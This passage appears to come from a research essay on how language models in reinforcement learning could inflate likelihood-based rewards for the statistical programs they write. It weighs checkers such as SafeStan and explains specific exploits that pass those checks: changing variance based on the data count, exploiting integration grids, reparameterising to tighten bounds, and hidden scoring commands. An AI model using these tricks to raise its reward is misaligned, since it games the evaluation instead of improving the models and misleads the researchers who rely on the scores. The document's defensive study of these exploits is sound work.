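The remaining models are harder to accommodate. Of these, 109 need a custom algorithm to calculate the likelihood, including models of animals that researchers capture and release, and of patients who leave a study before it ends. These are standard scientific models, and there are legitimate reasons for their code to calculate the score itself.

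### Measuring the mass instead

A scorer could accept any program and measure its total probability mass by estimating the likelihood of every possible outcome. Three coin flips require eight estimates, but 30 flips require 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a thousandth of a second each, checking one program would take about 12 days. A static checker reads the code once, however many flips there are.

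Measuring mass tests the numbers a program produces, so it does not depend on a list of forbidden constructs. It caught the program that copied its coin's bias from the flip. A scorer could save time by testing a random sample of sequences, but a program could then add mass only to the sequence it predicts. A random sample of a thousand sequences from a billion would almost certainly miss that one.

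In the regression experiment, Karwowski and colleagues audited programs with a method that needs less computation. They kept the training data fixed and integrated the predicted density over the possible values of one new point. The same idea could also correct the scores. For coin flips, the scorer would run the program twice at each step, once with heads as the next flip and once with tails, and divide each likelihood by their total. The results are valid probabilities whatever the program contains, provided both likelihoods are finite and at least one is positive. Thirty flips would take 60 runs, and the program that copies the flip would get a probability of ½ each time. The experiments did not test this correction, which works only when each new data point has few possible values or an integral that is easy to compute.

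### Attacks that pass the checks

The theorem assumes that the scorer evaluates a program once on all the data. In the regression experiment, the reward was the log-likelihood of nine points minus that of the first eight. The subtraction cancels any constant bonus, but the program also receives the number of points, N, so it could use a standard deviation of 1,000 when N is 8 and 2.3 when N is 9. Each version has a mass of 1 and would satisfy SafeStan's rules, but the poor fit to eight points would raise the difference to about +40 nats, compared with −2.25 for an honest forecast. The numerical audit would expose this trick, and scoring all the points in a single run would prevent it. There is no report of a model discovering it.

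The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Karwowski and colleagues warn that their checks cannot prevent failures such as numerical overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the computer to store. Computer arithmetic can also invalidate proofs about neural networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs for which verification software had wrongly proved that small changes to the input would not change the network's output.

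A program can also exploit the method that estimates its likelihood. Suppose the scorer approximates an integral over the slope by summing values at grid points 0.01 apart, and a program gives the slope a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶. If 0 is a grid point, the sum counts the narrow peak as 0.01 wide and overstates the likelihood by a factor of about 4,000, or 8.3 nats. SafeStan would not reject the prior, because it is a built-in distribution with a mass of 1. A finer or adaptive grid would reduce the error but take longer.

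Estimates that tend to be too low are safer as rewards. Domke used a lower bound, whose average never exceeds the true log-likelihood, because statisticians often consider estimates from posterior samples unreliable. A model cannot raise its average reward above the true value by making such a bound inaccurate, but it can still gain by writing programs for which the bound is tighter.

Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, measured this effect on a textbook model of results from eight schools. One version of the program draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The other draws a standard normal value, multiplies it by τ and adds μ. Although both versions define the same model and have exactly the same likelihood, Domke's procedure with 20 random draws per estimate gave the second 1.9 times the weight of the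 first, a difference of 0.66 nats. With 2,000 draws, the ratio was still 1.3. In a simulated problem with 64 groups, the corresponding ratios were 8.9 and 3.2.

These gaps are large enough to change which program scores highest. The biased-coin program in Domke's earlier example beat the fair-coin program by only 0.25 nats. A model in training could therefore learn to raise its score by rewriting its programs without improving them. Xu found that the first version sometimes scored higher with a cruder approximation, so no single style is always better. The proposed fix is to generate versions of each program from templates, verify that they are equivalent, and keep the highest bound. This requires extra computation for every program.

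Checkers also have to recognise the many ways languages let programs change their scores. Pyro, NumPyro and WebPPL have a command called `factor`, and Turing.jl has `@addlogprob!`. In the older languages BUGS and JAGS, programmers get a similar effect by observing an invented zero or one. A checker that looked only for scoring commands would miss this, but the safe language's ban on observing invented values covers it.

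A valid program may still be a bad model. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that 15–47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically misspecified. A typical mistake is to use a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows. Such a program still has a mass of 1, so its log score is valid and penalises the poor fit. In a separate test, statistical checks that did not rely on a correct reference program caught 62–78% of the planted errors.

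Passing a check can also make a model less likely to fix a program's remaining faults. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 25% of faulty programs when told they had passed their unit tests, and 75% when given no test results. Each rate comes from only a few attempts, but it would still be wise to tell a model that a program that passes SafeStan has valid probabilities but may rest on wrong assumptions.

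### Freedom for modellers, limits for models in training

The constructs that make hacking possible are in these languages for good reasons. *Stan* (Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, 2017) describes a Stan program as defining a log probability function over parameters, given the data. Adding a constant to that function does not change a scientist's estimates of the parameters. Custom terms let the scientist encode expert knowledge or a likelihood that Stan's developers did not anticipate. The scientist gains nothing by inflating the score, so banning these terms would exclude 38% of the surveyed models for little benefit.

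Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring higher, and training may test hundreds of its programs at every step. One honest modeller in a thousand might misuse a bonus term by accident, but training can reward that misuse most and make it a habit. Reviewers cannot read every program, and names such as "bias_prior" can mislead them. Karwowski and colleagues therefore defend the restrictions for programs under optimisation, where any exception may become a way to cheat, but consider them unnecessarily strict for trusted modellers.

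A research team can keep ordinary Stan for its own analyses and require SafeStan whenever a likelihood serves as a reward. If the restricted language lacks something useful, the team can add it as a built-in operation after proving that it always produces a normalised distribution. The formal language already permits such additions. A hidden Markov model, for example, would need one proof, after which every program could use it. This takes more work than allowing `target +=`, and an error in a proof would give every program access to the same exploit.
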